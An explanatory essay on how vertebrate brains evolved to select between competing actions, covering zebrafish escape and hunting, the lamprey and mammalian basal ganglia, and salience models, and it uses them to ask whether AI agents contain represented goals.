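# What the Evolution of Action Selection Implies About Goals in AI Agents

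## What are action selection, affordances and goals?

Action selection is the process that determines which of several incompatible actions an animal or machine performs at a given moment. Neuroscientists, animal behaviour researchers and roboticists all study it, because any agent with one body and several things worth doing needs a way to choose between them. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because people explain what AI agents do much as they explain what animals do, by naming a goal. Animal behaviour researchers have long disputed whether such explanations describe anything inside the animal.

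A small, hungry fish is turning towards prey drifting ahead of it when a dark shape on its left starts to grow quickly. The fish can swim forward and feed, or bend away and flee. It uses the same trunk muscles for both, and a movement halfway between the two would neither catch the prey nor escape the shape.

Larval zebrafish face something similar in the laboratory. *From perception to behavior*, an account of how the larvae hunt, reports that they tend to approach small spots, five to eight degrees across in their field of view, and avoid larger ones. Experimenters imitate an attacking predator with a looming stimulus, a dark shape that expands rapidly from a single point. *Contributions of Luminance and Motion to Visual Escape and Habituation* reports that if the stimulus is conspicuous enough, the larva quickly bends its body and then swims in a powerful burst.

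*Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes action selection as a problem that arises whenever two or more brain systems, such as those for feeding and defence, need the same limited motor resource at the same time. *Attentional switching in larval zebrafish* notes that most animals, perhaps all, deal with such competing needs one at a time. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the forebrain, resolve much of this competition.

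In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek (2022) separates the fish's choice of what kind of action to take from its choice of where to go, which means how far to bend and how hard to swim. Both choices use the same light on the retina, but in different ways. When the fish is choosing between feeding and fleeing, all that matters about the shape is that it is a threat, but its exact position matters a great deal for choosing a heading, as does the position of any stone in the way.

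Feeding and fleeing also require different ways of choosing a direction. A fish that steered between two prey would miss both, so it has to choose one. But when a fish flees two predators, the average of the two escape directions takes it away from both (Cisek, 2019, *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*).

### Affordance, key stimulus, impetus and salience

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, to mean what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. An affordance is an action that the present surroundings make possible for a particular agent. A gap between two stones affords escape to a small fish but not to a pike. In Gibson's example, a human hand can grasp a cube five inches across but not one ten inches across.

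Affordances depend on the animal's body but not on its current needs. Gibson differed here from earlier psychologists, who held that a postbox attracts only a person with a letter to send. He argued that the postbox always affords posting letters, and only its attraction changes. Similarly, the prey affords eating even to a fish that is full. Animals can also misperceive affordances, as when a person walks into a closed glass door after mistaking it for an opening.

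Besides knowing what it can do, the fish must recognise what sort of situation it is in. Ethologists, the biologists who study species-typical behaviour, use the term "key stimulus" for a cue that signals a certain kind of situation, such as food or threat, and so favours one kind of action. For the fish, rapid dark expansion is a key stimulus for escape. Such a cue can be crude, which is why a disc on a screen can trigger escape, but evolution or experience can also tune it. *Reef fish escape responses selectively match predator attack speeds* tested wild fish with shapes looming at a range of speeds and found that the speeds that triggered escape matched those at which a local predator attacks.

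Cisek calls the conditions that motivate an action its "impetus". The action tends to remove those conditions, which makes the process a negative feedback loop. For a fish, hunger with food present is the impetus for eating, which reduces both the hunger and the food. If the food runs out while the fish is still hungry, the impetus becomes hunger without food, and the fish goes searching. A looming shape is the impetus for fleeing, which takes the fish away from the shape. Cisek says an impetus need not involve a representation of anything, or even a comparison between the present state and a desired one.

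The fish in the example has two impetuses at once, and something has to weigh them. Salience is the strength with which an action bids for control, computed from outer cues and inner state. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, worked with a small robot that makes the idea concrete. It collects foil-covered cylinders in a walled arena, roughly as a hungry rat collects food pellets. The robot has five action systems, among them one for seeking cylinders and one for following walls. Each computes its own salience as a weighted sum of outer cues (+1 if present, −1 if absent), two drives loosely like hunger and fear, and a "busy" signal that is non-zero only while the action is already under way. A version for the fish would look like this:

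*salience of feeding = w₁ × (prey in view) + w₂ × (hunger) + w₃ × (already feeding)*

*salience of fleeing = v₁ × (looming shape) + v₂ × (fear) + v₃ × (already fleeing)*

The fish takes the action with the larger sum, and the last term in each line keeps it from switching back and forth when the two are close. Prescott and colleagues treat salience as a "common currency", so the selection mechanism needs to receive only the salience of each option, not information about what the option is. They add that brains may also select actions without using salience. Still, the design shows that a machine can select actions without a description of an outcome, since the sums contain cues, drives and weights but no term for a full stomach or a safe refuge.

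Animal experiments support the role of inner state in the contest between actions. According to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, hunger and similar states set the value of whatever competes with escape. In *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish*, Puvvada, Hladnik and colleagues (2026) measured this by showing moving dots, 1 to 30 degrees across, to starved and fed larvae. The starved larvae avoided the 1- and 2-degree dots less often than the fed ones did, but avoidance did not differ significantly between the groups for dots of 5 degrees or more. A drug that imitates a satiety signal made starved larvae avoid the smallest dots about as often as fed larvae did.

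Inner state may also affect behaviour without such a contest. In *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*, Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou (2025) let sticklebacks feed on bloodworms and then attacked them with a decoy heron. The fish that had eaten more fled later, whereas one might expect them to flee sooner if hunger and fear simply pulled against each other. Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou suggest that feeding takes up attention and that digestion competes for the oxygen that a fast escape needs. A late escape is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the urge to feed was stronger than the urge to flee.

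### Three things called a goal

Someone watching the fish bolt might say that its goal is to get away. This could mean any of three things, and much of the confusion about goals in animals and machines comes from switching between these meanings.

It could mean that getting away is the end state that the behaviour reliably reaches. Such an end state is an implicit goal when nothing inside the agent represents it. The clearest case is a much simpler animal, the amphioxus, a small marine relative of the vertebrates. As Cisek describes it, a patch of light-sensitive cells at the front of its nervous system fires when the light drops, which triggers fast swimming. The animal swims until it is out of the shadow. An observer can predict that it will end up in the light, but the circuit only responds to dimming and has no representation of a well-lit place.

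It could mean that the fish has a represented goal, an internal state that stands for an outcome and that the fish uses to choose actions. A fish would have such a goal if it fled to an out-of-sight crevice because it remembered being safe there.

"Goal" could also mean the result for which natural selection shaped the escape system, which philosophers usually call its function. Fish flee because ancestors that fled left more offspring, and no fish has to represent offspring for this to happen. The behaviour also need not serve its function every time. A larva that flees from a disc on a laboratory screen reaches its implicit goal, because nothing looms any more, but it is no safer than before. For a machine, the equivalent of a function is what its designers built it to do.

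The term "goal-directed" is also confusing. Cisek observes that people call behaviour "stimulus-response" when the disturbance comes from outside, such as a predator, and "goal-directed" when it comes from inside, such as growing hunger. By this usage, the fish is goal-directed when it feeds but only reacting when it flees, although both behaviours are feedback loops of the same form. The biologist David McFarland went further in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, where he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directedness at all.

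### Two senses of representation

Whether the fish has a represented goal depends on what "represent" means. In the weak sense, neural activity represents a fact if an observer can decode the fact from it. In the strong sense, the activity represents the fact only if the system itself uses it as a stand-in for the fact.

The weak sense is very broad. In a remark that a correspondent posted, with permission, to the online discussion *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, Cisek objected that "by that definition, heartbeat represents running speed". A physiologist could estimate a runner's speed from the pulse, but the system that controls the runner's legs does not use the pulse to measure their speed. Likewise, an experimenter who recorded from the fish's brain might well be able to decode the position of the nearest refuge, but that would not establish that the fish was using the recorded activity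 to stand for the refuge. To find out, the experimenter would have to alter the activity and see whether the fish then swam as though the refuge had moved.

Cisek prefers a continuum. At one end is activity that makes sense only as part of a particular control loop, which he thinks is true of most neural activity. For example, cells in the insula, a region of the cortex, might respond to an apple only when the animal is hungry, because they guide feeding. Towards the other end are cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, which might respond to apples whatever the animal needs. Cisek calls these representations "descriptive" and suspects that they are rare. He suggests they could have evolved because an animal that notes where an apple is when full can come back for it when hungry. A loop that depends only on present hunger and a visible apple would not allow this.

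### How a learned agent chooses

The builders of the cylinder-collecting robot tuned its weights by hand. In a learned agent, training sets them. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into an action, and nowadays the policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During reinforcement learning the agent acts, and a procedure that the developers chose scores the results with a number, the reward. A simulated fish might get +1 for each prey it catches and −10 for being caught. A training algorithm then works out the gradient, that is, the direction in which to nudge each parameter so as to make the action just taken more likely, and scales the nudge by the reward. In its simplest form the update is

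*Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)*

where θ stands for the parameters, α is a small step size, R is the total reward that followed the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. Actions that led to high reward become more likely and actions that led to punishment less so. Psychologists know the animal counterpart as Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which, as *A behavioral task for investigating action discovery, selection and switching* explains, good outcomes strengthen the actions that produced them. Cisek gives bursts of the neurotransmitter dopamine a similar role in early vertebrates. Developers of agents built on language models usually train the network to predict text first and apply rewards afterwards. In either case the reward enters the rule that changes the network and need not enter the network itself. When training stops, the simulated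 fish can go on hunting with nobody keeping score.

Agents also differ in how they choose. Under model-free control, an agent stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate. (A policy that maps observations straight to actions, with no stored values, also counts as model-free.) Under model-based control, the agent predicts what each action would lead to and judges how good that outcome would be now. Suppose the fish has often fed in a weed bed to its left, and then falls ill after eating the same kind of prey somewhere else. A model-free fish keeps its high stored value for turning left until it turns left again and has a bad result. A model-based fish predicts that turning left leads to that prey, and stays away at once. It can do this only because it represents the outcome in the strong sense. The model-free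 fish's stored value reflects how much reward has followed the action, but not what the reward was.

The two fish may behave identically as long as nothing in the weed bed changes. Does behaviour that looks goal-directed require a represented goal? If it does, a capable AI agent must contain one, and investigators can hope to find and read it before the agent acts on it in a new setting. If it does not, even a competent agent may contain no represented goal, and investigators would have to predict its behaviour from the cues that trigger its actions and the training that linked those cues to the actions.

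## How did vertebrate brains come to choose between actions?

Cisek answers this question with a history that begins with animals that could do little more than feed where they were or swim somewhere else. It then adds abilities in the order they seem to have appeared on the line leading to humans. The main rule of his method, which he calls "phylogenetic refinement", is that every mechanism in the theory must be a modification of one that an ancestor already had. If the history is right, much of the machinery for choosing actions is older than anything that deserves to be called a represented goal. Some steps in the history rest on decades of experiments in many species, but others are guesses, which Cisek usually labels as such.

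### How to study a brain that no longer exists

Brains leave few useful fossils, so researchers compare living animals, looking for homologous structures, which are those that two species inherited from a common ancestor. The lamprey, a jawless fish shaped like an eel, is valuable because its line separated from the human line at least half a billion years ago. If lampreys and mammals share a circuit in detail, their common ancestor probably had it. The amphioxus branched off even earlier, so it offers clues about the time before vertebrates. Neither animal is our ancestor, and both lines have been evolving for as long as ours has. Cisek and Hayden (2022) point out in *Neuroscience needs evolution* that the ancestors of the amphioxus remained filter feeders for most of that time, so it may have changed less than most animals.

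Embryos provide more evidence, because biologists can match brain parts across distantly related species by where they form in the embryo and which genes are active there, even when the adult brains look very different. These patterns change little over evolution because a brain develops in stages that each depend on the one before, so a mutation that alters an early stage usually disrupts the later ones. Cisek and Hayden give the example of the vertebrate retina, whose light-sensitive cells face away from the light. In distant ancestors, these cells faced outwards from a flat sheet of nervous tissue. The sheet later folded into a tube, which left them facing inwards, and natural selection could not turn them round without disrupting the rest of development.

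Shared parts do not guarantee a shared ability, however. Birds and bats both fly with front limbs that they inherited from a common ancestor, but that ancestor could not fly. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, uses this example as a warning and sets three conditions for dating an ability to the early members of a group:

- **In-group:** varied, early-branching members of the group have the ability and produce it with homologous neural machinery.
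- **Out-group:** animals that branched off before the group arose lack the ability or produce it with different machinery. Failing that, the simplest family tree, the one with the fewest gains and losses, has the ability arising within the group.
- **Stem-group:** the ability would have been useful to the group's first members, given how they lived.

Bennett applies the conditions to steering towards food and away from danger. Nematode worms do this, weighing one cue against another. They will cross a strip of copper, which repels them, if the smell of food beyond it is strong enough relative to the copper, and a food smell that attracts a hungry worm often has no effect on a well-fed one. Sea anemones, whose line split off earlier, mostly wait for food to arrive. Some of their relatives, such as box jellyfish, do steer around obstacles, but with eyes that most researchers think evolved separately.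 Fossils show small worm-like animals moving over microbial mats on the ancient sea floor, where following a chemical trail would have been useful. Bennett concludes that steering with nerves and muscles arose in the first bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side whose descendants include worms, insects and vertebrates. This conclusion rests mainly on the in-group and out-group conditions. The stem-group condition rules out little, because it is easy to think of a use for almost any ability.

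### Staying, leaving and fleeing

In Cisek's reconstruction, the early chordates (the group that contains amphioxus and the vertebrates) switched between two ways of foraging. While the animal was eating plenty of food, its dopamine stayed high and its movements kept it in the same patch. When it ate less, its dopamine fell and it swam farther away. It could therefore choose between exploiting one patch and exploring for another without knowing where the food was.

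The evidence for dopamine's part in this comes from nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates. Cisek notes that in all of these animals, dopamine is released after food intake and promotes searching close to the last meal. He calls the rest of the scenario "hypothetical". He also observes that alternating short local searches with long trips is an efficient way to find scattered food, and that species from microorganisms to human hunter-gatherers move in this pattern. These observations suggest that the behaviour is useful, but they are not evidence about its mechanism, since microorganisms have no neurons to release dopamine.

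Early chordates could flee from shadows, as amphioxus does, but with a single patch of light-sensitive cells they could not tell where a shadow came from. Cisek argues that in the lineage leading to vertebrates, this patch split in two and the halves moved to the sides of the head. Each half came to connect mainly with the opposite side of the tectum, a region of the midbrain, and each side of the tectum drove the swimming circuits on its own side. A shadow on the left therefore excited the right side of the tectum, and the animal turned right before swimming away. As the eyes folded into cups and began to form images, the tectum expanded into a map of visual space in which each position had its own escape movement.

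To approach a stimulus, animals needed only one more crossed pathway. The front part of the visual map, which receives input from the space ahead of the animal, acquired connections down to the opposite side of the body. Activity in that part of the map then turned the animal towards the stimulus, which allowed early vertebrates to hunt by sight.

This step is among the best supported in the sequence. Researchers have stimulated the tectum electrically in lampreys, fish and rodents and produced both kinds of movement, depending on where they placed the electrode. In rodents, Cisek reports, the part of the map that covers the space overhead triggers defensive movements, and the part that covers the space below triggers approach. That suits an animal whose predators often come from above and whose food lies near the ground. In macaques, chemically activating the deep layers makes the animals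 cower, vocalise and threaten. Which kind of movement evolved first remains uncertain. The idea that escape did relies heavily on the amphioxus, in which Cisek describes a circuit for visual escape but none for visual approach.

### Choosing a system and choosing a target

Once an animal has both circuits, it faces what Cisek calls a "between-system" decision, whether to approach or flee. In the lamprey, this decision depends largely on a difference in sensitivity. Small objects excite the low-threshold approach cells. A large looming object also excites the high-threshold escape cells, and the escape circuit then inhibits approach. Zebrafish begin to sort the two kinds of stimulus before the tectum processes them. According to *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit*, nerve fibres carrying prey-like signals mainly end in the upper layers of the tectum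 that receive input from the eye, while fibres sensitive to looming end in deeper ones.

The animal must then make a "within-system" decision about where to go. Averaging the directions of two stimuli can work when they are predators but fails when they are prey. Suppose a fish is facing 0° and two prey are each 10 mm away, one at −50° (left) and the other at +50° (right). If the fish swam along the average heading, 0°, it would never get closer than 7.7 mm to either. It could instead pick one and ignore the other, which neuroscientists call a winner-take-all choice.

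With two predators at the same angles, the heading directly away from the left one is +130°, and the heading directly away from the right one is −130°. When the fish combines these headings, the sideways parts cancel and it swims straight back, at 180°. If the predators stay still, its distance from each one initially grows by about 0.64 mm for every millimetre it swims. If the fish instead chose a winner and fled only from the left predator, at +130°, it would get about 0.17 mm closer to the right one for every millimetre it swam.

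Brains have the wiring for winner-take-all choices. *Spatiotemporal interplay between multisensory excitation and recruited inhibition* describes how this works in the lamprey tectum. Signals from the eye excite the output cells directly and also excite inhibitory cells, which suppress output cells across the rest of the map. The strongest stimulus can therefore suppress responses to the others. Birds have a midbrain nucleus that does something similar over long distances. Goddard, Mysore and colleagues (2014) activated small spots in this nucleus with light and found that its inhibitory cells also inhibit one another throughout the nucleus, which theorists had proposed as the most efficient arrangement for flexible selection (*Spatially Reciprocal Inhibition of Inhibition within a Stimulus Selection Network*).

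The evidence that escape works by averaging is weaker than the geometry suggests. *Neural circuitry for stimulus selection in the zebrafish visual system* (Fernandes, Mearns and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tracked freely swimming larvae while projecting expanding discs from below, which moved to keep pace with the fish. In one condition two discs both expanded at 90° per second, and in another the second disc expanded at only 60° per second. The results were a mixture of winner-take-all and averaging. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *In a tight spot* (2021), when two simulated predators approached from left and right at the same speed, the fish fled from one and disregarded the other most of the time, but sometimes swam through the middle. Cisek cites this study for his view of escape, which it supports only in part.

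Other zebrafish experiments support this conclusion. *Precise visuomotor transformations underlying collective behavior in larval zebrafish* reports that larvae shown an equally large stimulus in each eye turned away from one side or the other about equally often, without the increase in forward swimming that averaging would predict. One reason may be that a fast escape starts with a sharp bend, and a fish cannot bend both ways. *A choice motif* describes a hindbrain circuit that seems built to force this choice, because inhibitory neurons on each side of the brain suppress those on the other. When researchers destroyed these neurons on one side with a laser, the fish responded faster and turned more often towards that side. So fish sometimes respond to two threats by averaging, but not as a rule. According to *Visuomotor decision-making through multifeature convergence in the larval zebrafish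 hindbrain*, how a brain combines averaging with winner-take-all competition is still an open question.

### A forebrain that learns when to act

A tectum with built-in detectors for prey and looming shapes can handle only the situations it evolved to handle. In early vertebrates, the front of the brain expanded into a new region, the telencephalon. Its outer part, the pallium, later gave rise to the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, and its inner part became the basal ganglia. Cisek proposes that the side of the pallium combined smell, touch and vision into an estimate of the animal's situation, then released either approach or escape through the basal ganglia, which otherwise keep movement circuits inhibited. Bursts of dopamine strengthened the links between situations and actions that had led to good outcomes. The animal could now learn when to approach, while the tectum continued to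 steer its movements.

In Cisek's account, the middle part of the pallium, the future hippocampus, controlled longer journeys. At first it learned gradients, such as plumes of odour, that led to richer places. The division of labour between the two parts of the pallium is Cisek's own proposal, but there is independent evidence that the hippocampal part has long dealt with places. In *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Bennett applies his three conditions to memory for locations relative to landmarks. He dates this memory to the early vertebrates, because it depends on this part of the pallium, which has no homologue in invertebrates. A fish needs this kind of memory to flee to a remembered refuge, so one ingredient of a represented goal may be as old as the vertebrates. It is only one ingredient, because an animal can know where a place is without choosing it for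 what is there.

### What lampreys and mammals share

Much of what researchers know about the early forebrain comes from Sten Grillner, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute, who have studied the lamprey brain structure by structure. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) review the findings in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. The lamprey has all the main parts of the mammalian basal ganglia, with the same basic connections and neurotransmitters. Its striatum, where signals enter the basal ganglia, also has the same two classes of output cell, and dopamine excites one class and dampens the other. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, call the circuit "virtually identical" in lampreys and mammals, and extend the comparison to particular types of ion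 channel and receptor.

The circuit also seems to do the same job. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* (Pérez-Fernández, Barandela and Jiménez-López, 2021) reports that when researchers used a toxin to deplete lampreys of dopamine, the animals moved less, became rigid and reacted slowly, much as people with Parkinson's disease do. In other experiments, lamprey dopamine neurons responded more strongly the faster a looming dot expanded, but their response no longer varied with speed when the experimenters inactivated the tectum.

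Suryanarayana and colleagues report that the lamprey pallium has a visual area laid out as a map of the retina, an area for touch, and a motor area. This was a bigger surprise, because most researchers had assumed that the lamprey pallium dealt mainly with smell. Electrically stimulating the motor area moves the eyes, mouth or trunk, or makes the animal swim. About 22% of the neurons in the lamprey pallium are inhibitory, roughly the same proportion as in mammals.

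Lamprey and mammalian brains also differ. The lamprey pallium has three layers, whereas most of the mammalian cortex has six. The lamprey has no limbs, its cerebellum is rudimentary, and its thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex in mammals) lacks distinct nuclei. Two parts of the basal ganglia that are separate in mammals are intermingled in lampreys, as they are in birds. Rodents have a class of basal ganglia cells that can stop a movement already under way, and nobody knows whether lampreys have them. *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness* points out that the lamprey's basal ganglia send their commands mainly to the brainstem, while those of mammals send them mainly through the thalamus to the cortex. This difference matters more than the others for later steps in the history.

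Suryanarayana and colleagues think of the lamprey's basal ganglia as a small set of modules for basic functions such as locomotion, posture, orienting and eye movements. Later vertebrates added modules as their repertoires grew. Estimates of when the two lines split include about 560 million years ago (Suryanarayana and colleagues), about 520 million (Cisek) and 500 million (Frost-Nylén and colleagues), but the argument holds for any of these dates. The two lines are very unlikely to have evolved such closely matching basal ganglia independently, so there is a strong case that the basal ganglia are as old as the vertebrates. The case for the pallium is a little weaker. Cisek allows that lampreys might have evolved their sensory and motor areas independently, although he thinks the connections and cell properties make inheritance from a common ancestor more likely.

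### Did insects inherit the same circuit?

Insects also have to choose between actions, and the central complex, a structure in the middle of the brain, helps them do it. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) compares it with the basal ganglia. A cockroach whose brain is disconnected from its nerve cord will still walk forwards if something touches its abdomen, but it cannot change direction in response to a new cue. A cat without its forebrain can likewise walk on a treadmill but cannot adjust its gait to new stimuli. Both groups, then, need the front of the brain to choose how and where to walk, but not to walk.

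The comparison extends from behaviour to brain circuits. Fiore and colleagues report that the fruit fly's central complex divides the space around the animal among a row of modules, which compete until a few gain a stable output to the circuits that control movement. Dopamine modulates this competition, as it does in the vertebrate basal ganglia, and similar genetic programmes build both structures in the embryo. Fiore and colleagues take this to imply that the two structures share an ancestor more than 540 million years old, but they only "speculate" that the way the circuits compute also dates back to that ancestor.

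The amphioxus is a problem for this idea. It is much more closely related to vertebrates than insects are, yet it has, in Cisek and Hayden's words, "only a vague precursor of a telencephalon". If the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates already had a selection circuit of this kind, the amphioxus line must have lost most of it. This is possible, since a filter feeder has few decisions to make. But Bennett places the origin of the basal ganglia in the early vertebrates, and Cisek describes them as developing from the vertebrate telencephalon, long after the insect and vertebrate lines split. The similarities in development do not settle whether the circuit was inherited, because two lineages can inherit the same materials and separately evolve the same structure from them, as birds and bats did with wings. If that happened here, the resemblance would suggest that the problem of choosing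 between actions itself favours this kind of solution.

### Land and the conjecture about affordances

When vertebrates moved onto land, they could see much further. Distant trees and hills became landmarks, which favoured animals that could navigate by them. As some direct evidence for this step, Cisek cites experiments in which toads used the geometry of their surroundings to find water, and the hippocampal part of the pallium became more active as they did so.

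Cisek's boldest suggestion concerns the dorsal pallium, which lies between the side and the middle of the pallium. In reptiles it forms a thin sheet called the dorsal cortex, and in mammals it became the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He proposes that the dorsal pallium originally detected affordances, such as a branch the animal can climb or a gap it can hide in. For example, as a lizard runs towards an overhang, the bright surface above the opening moves quickly up its field of view, while the dark area below expands slowly. If the edge between the two lies just above the point the lizard is heading for, the gap will shelter it. Cells could detect this pattern from only rough information about position, motion and brightness.

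The visual input to a turtle's dorsal cortex forms hardly any map of space, so it is hard to see how the cortex could help guide movement. Cisek replies that the tectum already has an excellent map, so the cortex only had to signal that a hiding place was there and release the tectum to do the steering. He cites recordings in turtles from which researchers could decode where and when a stimulus had appeared. These show that the information is present, but not that the turtle uses it to find shelter. He accepts that the idea "remains speculative" and that experiments which could test it do not seem to exist. Lampreys complicate the account because they have a map of the retina in their pallium. Either early vertebrates had such a map and the ancestors of turtles lost most of it, or lampreys evolved theirs separately.

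### Night and the neocortex

The ancestors of mammals became small and nocturnal. Their vision declined, the tectum shrank, and they came to rely mainly on smell, hearing and touch. They could use their whiskers to find gaps to squeeze through. Cisek thinks this reliance on touch helped to drive the growth of the neocortex. The wiring of the neocortex also made it easier to expand. Fibres from the thalamus enter it at right angles to the surface and form columns, so it could grow by adding more columns without long connections, which use more resources.

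Mammals also elaborated the pathways from the cortex towards the spinal cord, although researchers dispute how new these pathways were. They gained a loop from the basal ganglia through the thalamus back to the cortex, so the basal ganglia could now release circuits in the cortex as they had long released circuits in the midbrain. According to Cisek, these cortical circuits formed "action maps", each for one class of behaviour, such as searching, handling food or eating. The basal ganglia selected the map, and competition within it determined the specific movement.

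Cisek illustrates this with an early mammal hunting insects at night. When it is hungry, it navigates to a place where there is usually food. Local cues lead it to a fallen trunk, and it digs there because it has found food that way before. When it uncovers a nest, it eats. If the nest runs out while it is still hungry, it digs again, and if that fails, it moves on. In Cisek's account, most of these switches need only a change in cues or hunger and a learned expectation of reward, which need not include any description of the insects, although an observer would probably say that the animal was carrying out a plan to find them. The trip to the feeding place is the hardest part to explain this way, because the animal is heading somewhere it cannot yet see, smell or touch.

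The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues proposed that the frontal and parietal cortex of primates contains action maps, organised around useful actions such as reaching, grasping, bringing something to the mouth or defending the body. Other researchers were sceptical at first, but Cisek reports that several laboratories have since found supporting evidence by stimulating or inactivating parts of the cortex in macaques, galagos, squirrel monkeys, tree shrews and rodents. The maps in macaques and galagos are so alike that the arrangement probably dates back to the first primates, about 70 million years ago. The existence of action maps is therefore well supported, but the claim that early mammals had separate regions for searching, handling and eating is an extrapolation from the brains of living mammals.

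### Life in the trees

Early primates lived among thin branches, where they grasped and leapt. Cisek proposes that the regions once used for handling food expanded into many specialised systems. One guides the hand to an object, another shapes the grip, and another directs the eyes. Each works in its own coordinates; the reaching system, for example, locates objects relative to the hand and the direction of gaze.

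Moving from tree to tree uses energy and exposes an animal to predators, so it helps to judge a fruit from a distance. Monkeys do this with the fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision. They look at one item at a time, and either go for it or look elsewhere. Cisek and Hayden argue that most natural choices take this form. An animal seldom meets two options side by side, as it does in a laboratory, and usually decides whether to accept the one in front of it or keep looking. On this view, a monkey glancing from one fruit to another is making the same kind of choice that earlier mammals made by running around.

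Cisek thinks primates evolved a further ability, to predict which affordances an action will create, as when pulling down a branch brings a fruit within reach. Bennett thinks animals began simulating possible outcomes to choose between actions much earlier, with the first mammals, partly because rats in experiments appeared to imagine where each option would lead before choosing.

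## How do the basal ganglia settle which action is released?

Lampreys and mammals share a basal ganglia circuit that inhibits movement systems by default and lifts that inhibition selectively. The best-known account of its purpose, *The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999), proposes that the basal ganglia are a central switch. Brain systems for feeding, fleeing, drinking and other behaviors send competing signals to this switch, which lets the strongest one reach the muscles and blocks the rest. Critics argue that the choice happens elsewhere, and that the basal ganglia mainly affect how soon and how vigorously an animal acts on it.

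### The case for a central switch

Part of the argument for a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. Competing systems could do without one if each inhibited all the others, because a system that became more active would weaken its rivals and so receive less inhibition from them. With n systems, this takes n(n − 1) connections. A central selector needs only about 2n, one to it and one from it for each system. For ten systems, that is 90 connections against 20, and adding an eleventh would take 20 more in the first design but only two in the second. Connections take resources to build and maintain, so Redgrave and colleagues expected evolution to favour a central selector where the competing systems lie far apart in the brain.

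A separate selector also makes a brain easier to modify. If the choice between feeding and fleeing depended on how the two circuits inhibited each other, a mutation that improved feeding might disrupt that choice. Redgrave and colleagues also considered the roboticist Rodney Brooks's design, which stacks a robot's behaviours in layers and gives the higher layers fixed priority. This works well for a robot with few tasks, but a good order of priority becomes hard to find as tasks multiply, and vertebrates seem to choose more flexibly.

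Redgrave and colleagues relied on anatomy to argue that the basal ganglia are a central selector, since the reasons above show only that one would be useful. The striatum receives signals from nearly the whole cortex and, through the thalamus, from the brainstem, while the output nuclei of the basal ganglia inhibit movement centres in many places. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* adds that in rats, the approach and escape regions of the superior colliculus (the mammalian tectum) reach the striatum largely through separate relays. The striatum could therefore receive separate requests for feeding and for fleeing. Redgrave and colleagues also expected many other circuits to settle conflicts of their own, as the tectum does when a fish picks one of two prey.

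Prescott and colleagues list four requirements for a good selector. It should pick the action with the strongest bid. It should suppress the other actions, so that a fleeing fish makes no feeding movements. It should switch cleanly, so that an action with even a slightly stronger bid wins quickly and decisively. It should also persist with an action whose bid has dropped a little, or the fish would dither whenever its hunger and fear were nearly equal. Persistence partly conflicts with clean switching, because a selector that persists has to stay with the current action when another's bid is only slightly stronger.

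### How the model circuit works

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the proposal into a computational model, which Humphries and Gurney later extended. Each action has its own channel through the circuit. The output cells fire all the time, and this firing inhibits the movement systems. When an action's salience rises, the model works as follows:

1. The salience signal excites striatal cells in that action's channel. These cells have a threshold, which filters out weak bids.
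2. Some of these cells belong to the "direct pathway" and inhibit the output cells of the same channel.
3. The subthalamic nucleus, a second entry point to the circuit, excites the output cells of every channel.
4. In the winning channel, inhibition outweighs excitation and the output cells fall quiet. In the losing channels, the output cells fire as much as before or more.
5. The winner's movement system, now free of inhibition, can act.

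Neuroscientists call the last step disinhibition, which permits an action but does not cause it. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments in which drugs removed the inhibition from the superior colliculus of rats. The rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if they could, biting it. These movements still needed a touch to trigger them.

Another nucleus, the external globus pallidus, adjusts the balance between the focused inhibition and the diffuse excitation so that the circuit works with different numbers of competing actions. Striatal cells of the "indirect pathway" act through this nucleus to raise the inhibitory output, which holds actions back. The subthalamic nucleus may also help an animal stop what it is doing. If a predator attacks a feeding fish, a quick burst of subthalamic activity could restore inhibition everywhere, which would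 interrupt feeding before fleeing is selected.

To connect the circuit to a robot, Prescott and colleagues converted the output in each channel into a gating signal, e:

*e = L(1 − y/c)*

Here y is the channel's output, c is the output when there are no bids, and L keeps the result between 0 and 1. If c is 0.20 and a bid lowers y to 0.05, then e = 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75, and the robot receives that action's motor command at three-quarters strength. If y stays at 0.20, e is 0 and the action has no effect. Prescott and colleagues count an action as fully selected when e is at least 0.95, which in this example requires y to be 0.01 or less.

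Dopamine changes how strongly the striatum responds to salience. The model represents the background level of dopamine by a number λ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the input by (1 + λ) in the direct pathway and by (1 − λ) in the indirect pathway. For a salience of 0.5, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the weighted input from 0.6 to 0.7 in the direct pathway and reduces it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the indirect pathway. Both changes lower the output, so more dopamine makes every gate easier to open. The model leaves out the brief bursts of dopamine that act as a teaching signal.

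### A robot with too little or too much dopamine

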